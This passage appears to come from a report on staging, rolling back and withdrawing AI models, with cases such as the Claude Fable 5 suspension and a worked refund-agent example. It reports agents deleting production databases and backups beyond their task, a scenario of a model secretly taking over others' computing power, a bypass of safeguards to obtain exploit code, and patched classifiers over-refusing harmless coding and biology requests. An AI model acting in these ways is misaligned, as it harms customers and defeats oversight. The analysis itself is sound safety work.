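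Another weakness of limiting access to trusted customers is that it keeps out the people most likely to misuse a model. Testers can imitate them. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. But real attackers may try methods the testers didn't think of.

### How long a stage should last

A stage has to last long enough for the developer to collect the necessary conversations and see their consequences. If an error in an accounting program shows up only when a company closes its books at the end of the month, three days of heavy use early in the month may not reveal it. Reviewers also need time to examine the last results before the developer expands the rollout.

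A longer rollout stage gives participants more time to come to depend on the new version. If a canary release reassigns people at random each day, they can't easily form habits around the new version, but slow effects on them are also hard to detect. Keeping the same people in the canary for months reveals more of those effects but lets dependence grow.

Customers selected for a preview may come to depend on it sooner because they know they have it and can build software for it. Once they use that software for real work and would need notice before the model changed, the preview has its own dependents. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page listed only a general model name and no dated version to pin, so customers could build on the model but couldn't keep the exact version they had tested.

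A developer can limit this dependence by setting an end date for the preview, capping use and requiring customers to keep a fallback. Customers can also stage their own adoption. OpenAI lets organisations restrict Astra to approved websites and applications, so a team can start with a few low-risk tasks. These measures work best if they are in place before customers connect the preview to anything important.

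### The costs of delay and unequal access

If the new version corrects an existing fault, a slow rollout prolongs the harm from that fault. Suppose a developer gives a correction to 1% of users at once, 10% after three days, 50% after six and everyone after nine. The average user waits just over a week. The delay may be worthwhile if the old fault is mild and the correction could introduce something worse, but a severe fault justifies shorter stages or an immediate patch for everyone.

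New safeguards can also make a released model less useful for legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could interrupt such work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks unrelated to security. Infobae reported that GPT‑6.2, with stricter limits, was less useful than GPT‑6 Astra for permitted cyber work.

A company that delays a release can also lose customers to rivals that don't wait. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause in training and testing when it called for common standards. The problem is real, though OpenAI also has an interest in rules that slow its competitors. Minimum checks for every developer would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, but they would still delay useful products.

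Selected access distributes the benefits and risks unevenly. Large firms with security teams may get time to repair their systems, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software waits. The early customers also encounter the model's faults first. A random canary spreads the benefits and risks more evenly, but it can't keep a dangerous capability away from attackers. For such a capability, it makes sense to choose early users by how well they can protect others, which could put the volunteer ahead of a much larger paying customer.

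## Rolling back or withdrawing a model that others depend on

When a fault gets through every stage of a rollout, the developer can return users to an earlier version or withdraw the model. OpenAI's rollback of GPT‑4o in April 2025 took about 24 hours, but it only had to restore the model people had been using days before. Rolling back helps less if the faulty version has been changing other people's records, and customers who have no replacement ready suffer more from a withdrawal.

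### What to restore together

A release often changes other parts of the system along with the model's weights, the numbers learned during training. Engineers adjust these parts to work together, so restoring only the old weights can produce a combination that nobody has tested.

| Part | What can go wrong if only this part stays at the newer version |
|---|---|
| Weights | The fault remains, if training caused it |
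| System prompt | The old model follows instructions meant to correct the new one's habits |
| Retrieval index (the stored documents that the model searches) | Searches fail because the embeddings come from a different model |
| Tool definitions | The old model sends requests in a format that the tools no longer accept |
| Serving settings (such as which model a name refers to) | Requests fail or reach the wrong model |

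A change to serving settings can cause an outage by itself. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) describes a configuration change that made most of the frontier chat models in Copilot, its coding assistant, unavailable for about 70 minutes on 17 June 2026. Engineers ended the outage by reverting the change.

A team can avoid mismatches between parts by saving them all as one numbered release and practising rolling back to it before launching the next. The retrieval index needs some care because a saved copy lacks every document added since. If a shop changed its returns policy on Wednesday, restoring Monday's index brings back the old policy.

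### A week of wrong refunds

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent issues 400 refunds a day. On Monday the shop installs a release with a new model and a new refund tool. When a customer returns one item from a larger order, the new version sometimes refunds the whole order and sometimes leaves out a delivery charge that the shop owes. An accountant notices a week later. By then the agent has approved 2,800 refunds, of which 140 are wrong (112 too high and 28 too low).

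Staff should first remove the agent's permission to issue refunds. That takes minutes, and each day they left it in place while preparing the rollback would add another 20 wrong refunds. They can also cancel any refunds that the payment company hasn't sent yet. If it sends them a day after approval, cancelling stops the last day's 20 wrong refunds and leaves 96 that were too high and 24 that were too low.

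Next, the shop restores the old release. But the agent spent the week writing notes on customers' accounts, such as "full refund agreed for partial return". The old version never had the fault, yet it may read such a note and pay the full amount. Staff could restore the agent's whole memory from Monday's copy, but they would lose a week of correct notes, including changes of address. Checking the notes that the faulty version wrote is safer, but staff can find them only if each note records which version wrote it.

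Once money has reached a customer, the shop can correct a mistake only through a *compensating action*, which offsets the earlier action and leaves both on record. The shop can pay the 24 underpaid customers what it owes them. It has to ask the 96 overpaid customers to return money, and some will refuse. If each request costs £10 in staff time and half the customers repay, asking is worthwhile only for overpayments above £20. The shop may write off larger sums too, since these customers did nothing wrong and might shop elsewhere if asked to repay.

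Compensation can introduce new errors. If the program that sends the 24 payments crashes halfway and starts over, some customers will receive the money twice, unless each payment has a unique reference that lets the payment company reject duplicates.

The last step is *reconciliation*, in which staff compare the agent's log with the payment company's records and with what the shop's rules require. They have to check all 2,800 refunds because customers who received too much rarely complain. They should calculate the correct amounts from the rules instead of asking the restored model, which makes mistakes too. They will probably also find problems outside the refund system. A refund for a whole order may have marked items the customer still has as returned. The stock system would then list goods that aren't in the warehouse, and the reordering program would have bought too few.

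The rollback itself might take an hour. If reconciliation takes three weeks, the intervention lag is about four weeks, and a faster rollback would hardly shorten it.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Refunds are a fairly easy case because the shop can offset one payment with another and has records of both. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes several cases in which little or nothing could be restored. A coding agent deleted a company's production database and every volume-level backup in about nine seconds, using an access token issued for managing domain names. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent, while testing what a booking system would let it do, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not give that person their place back.

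The study classes 60 incidents as noticed too late to stop. Of these, 54 involved high autonomy, meaning that the agent took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. That is 22% of the 242 high-autonomy incidents, compared with about 1% of the other 453 incidents. The study also counts 42 incidents in which someone tried and failed to stop the system or take over, and 42 in which those affected could not get the result repaired. One incident can belong to several categories, so these counts can't be added together.

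The incidents also don't show how often agents fail in these ways. They come from two public databases of harms and controversies, which rarely include mistakes that someone stopped in time, so late interventions are probably overrepresented. The search also missed some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that about 230 were missing in total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of ways to fail seems more reliable than the counts.

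Whether anyone can undo an agent's action depends largely on arrangements made before the agent acts. A company can keep backups that the agent's credentials can't access, or make deleted files recoverable for 30 days. If the shop had held every refund for three days before paying it, staff could have cancelled 60 of the 140 wrong refunds instead of 20, but every customer would have waited two more days. To catch all 140, the shop would have had to hold refunds for as long as it took to detect the problem.

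### How long a rollback stays easy

Rollback becomes more disruptive as dependents adapt to the new version. Suppose 100 customers have programs that depend on a model, and each week after an update, a tenth of the customers who haven't yet adapted their programs do so. Rolling back after one week disrupts 10 customers. After ten weeks it disrupts about 65, because for them the old version is another update that gets wrong some inputs the current version gets right. If a corrected new version would disrupt 30 customers, rollback is less disruptive only for the first three weeks. Dependence can therefore lengthen intervention lag by ruling out the fastest remedy, even if it slows nothing else.

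The older version may also have faults that people have forgotten, such as a security weakness that the update fixed, or it may have the same fault at a level nobody noticed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also withdrawing one or more earlier versions when it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem. In one of their scenarios, a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other customers. The company shuts it down and refuses to restore any earlier model until it has tested whether that model could do the same.

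### Fallbacks and contracts

Shutting a model down is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications. O'Brien and colleagues want safety-critical customers to have a fallback ready. This could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. The customer's contract would require the fallback, allow the developer to make corrections and include exceptions to any uptime guarantee. It should also set refund terms, because a company that already knows what it will owe is less likely to hesitate over the cost.

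Someone must also have the authority to act. In the same scenario, the trouble begins at about 1 a.m. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once they mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m., and its leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep, as the response plan allows. This kind of preparation can cut the decision stage to hours, but it doesn't help customers whose fallback doesn't work.

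A fallback that works for an afternoon may be useless over a month. Suppose a model answers 1,000 customer requests a day, and the company has kept five people who can each answer 60. The backlog grows by 700 requests a day and reaches 12,600 after 18 days. Using another model as the fallback avoids this problem, but that model may respond badly to prompts that engineers wrote for the first. Forrester's *Total Recall*, a commentary from an analyst firm, recommends testing fallback models before anyone needs them and listing every workflow that has a single model's name written into it. A company could also continuously send a small share of its ordinary requests to the fallback, so that staff notice when it stops working.

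The backup model should preferably come through a different service. In GitHub's outage, most of the frontier models became unavailable at the same time, so a customer who had planned to switch from one to another might have been unable to use either.

Letting a developer shut a model down conflicts with giving customers a version that stays the same. A bank that has spent months testing a model wants a promise that it will remain available, but a developer that discovers a dangerous fault needs to withdraw it quickly. Contracts can require long notice for planned retirements and allow immediate withdrawal in emergencies. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as an emergency, and customers have reason to want a much narrower definition than the developer does.

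### Retirement notices

The notice providers give before a planned retirement shows how much time they think customers need. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes six months as OpenAI's usual notice for generally available API models. People who use ChatGPT directly get less. OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6's retirement from ChatGPT about a month ahead, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). GitHub (2026) gave 32 days' notice before removing six models from Copilot. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists the dates for Anthropic and Google.

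| Where customers get the model | Model | Date and notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | GPT‑5 and o3 | 11 December 2026, six months | They fail with an error |
| ChatGPT | GPT‑5.6 Sol | 23 December 2026, about a month | Users must choose a newer model |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Opus 4.5 and five others | 1 September 2026, 32 days | Users must choose another model |
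| Anthropic's API | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026, tentative | They fail with an error |
| Google's API | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | From 1 December 2026 | They go to a newer model |

Google's arrangement keeps programs running, but their answers, speed and cost change without any error to alert the owner. An error causes an outage, which somebody will probably investigate. If a program does anything important and someone is watching it, an outage may do less harm than an unnoticed change.

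A model's withdrawal date can also depend on where a customer buys it. Copilot dropped Claude Opus 4.5 on 1 September, but in mid-November Anthropic still listed only an earliest possible retirement date for it. GitHub also made an exception for individual subscribers on annual plans, who kept Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Moving to the suggested replacement can take more than changing the model's name. OpenAI's replacement for GPT‑5 mini costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output, as TecAdmin points out, and it doesn't support one of the settings that GPT‑5 accepted. Fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day as their base model. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In mid-November TecAdmin listed GPT‑6.1 Sol among the replacements for GPT‑5 and its relatives, but by early December the recommendation was GPT‑6.2 Sol. A team that had just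 finished testing GPT‑6.1 Sol had to decide whether to start again with GPT‑6.2 Sol.

OpenAI says it will generally retire ChatGPT models that are two generations old to free computing power for newer ones. Regular retirement gives people less time to build on any one model, which should make each model easier to withdraw. It also forces them to adapt repeatedly, even when the old model had no fault. Adapting can be hard for people doing specialised work. One user, for example, called GPT‑5.6 Sol the only model usable for cybersecurity research, according to TechRadar.

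### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. It also reports that on 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models.

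According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. It restricted only some users, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

That evening, the programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a short message about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. He received an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A person can follow those instructions, but a program written to call only Fable will keep failing until somebody changes it.

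Companies that resold access had to act on the same news. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout Copilot that day. Vercel, whose gateway passes programs' requests to many companies' models, told users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know if or when Fable would return. Both kept Anthropic's other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to prepare to block or reroute software that could call the suspended models, and to record when they lost access and which model they used instead. That record would also help them find the affected work if the substitute proved worse.

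The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as the US commerce secretary confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored general access the next day, after an interruption of about 18 days, though customers of the large cloud services waited longer. Anthropic had not retrained the model. Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that Fable was the same model with updated classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

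The patch flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answered those instead. Zheng advised customers to list fallback models for such cases. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic questions in biology. The model had returned under its old name, but for some of its customers' work it no longer behaved as it had in June.

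The withdrawal came just over three days after the release, and the patch about three weeks after. The fast withdrawal is consistent with the argument that dependence slows correction. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but nobody had used it for more than three days, and they could return to models they already knew. The decision also came from a government that bore little of the burden of correction. A developer deciding for itself about a model that customers had built on for two years would be under far more pressure to wait.

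It is unclear whether the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Opus 4.8, to which it sent Fable's users. If so, the suspension left that capability widely available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders have little information to check it against because, by Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

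### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

In August 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several companies. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken contracts. The dispute was about the customer, and nobody claimed that the models were faulty.

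The contract strongly influenced how the withdrawal would go. OpenAI had a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor could choose an earlier date. Existing models would keep working during the notice period, but OpenAI would not supply new ones.

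Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic and that the two companies were talking, as The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reported. An average like this can hide a smaller group that relies almost entirely on OpenAI's models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), those users could switch to another company's model, install OpenAI's own coding extension, or connect Cursor to their own OpenAI account. The last option would cover chat and ordinary agent tasks but not autocomplete, background agents or automations, so it would be least useful to people who had built heavily on the connection.

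OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access beyond 12 November, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would also get the newer GPT‑6 models. It is unclear how many programmers had switched by then. Those who prepared for the deadline did work they turned out not to need, while those who ignored it only went without new OpenAI models for about three months.

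OpenAI had also restored GPT‑4o within days of removing it in August 2025. Each reversal may well be right, but customers who have seen two have less reason to prepare for the next announced withdrawal. That could be harmful if the next one concerns a dangerous fault and the date is final.

### Who can order a withdrawal

The Fable order was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence.

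The EU AI Act has a procedure closer to that description. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

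The decision stage would take longer with a dialogue than with an order that takes effect the same evening, but the provider could correct a mistaken reading of the evidence, and customers might have time to test a fallback. The export order seems better suited to a fault that could do irreversible damage within days, while the European procedure seems better for nearly all other faults.

A large customer can also force a withdrawal within its own organisation. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, so contractors had to replace models whose performance had not changed.

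### Released weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can take down the page and offer a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install the new version. Other people may have fine-tuned the faulty version and republished it under new names, and their users might never hear of the correction.

TecAdmin recommends open models because a model on a customer's own server never gets retired. The customer gets complete version stability, but the developer has no way to make a correction take effect. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a faulty open model, and each month half of those still using it switch to the corrected version. After six months, about 160 would still be using the faulty one. The real number would probably be higher, since some operators don't follow the developer's announcements, and if the fault is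 a missing safeguard, some will have chosen the model because it lacks that safeguard.

A company that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them if they leak. O'Brien and colleagues describe a case in which a company withdraws its model because attackers keep using another company's leaked model to defeat the filters. The company can later repair and restore its own model, but the leaked one stays in circulation.
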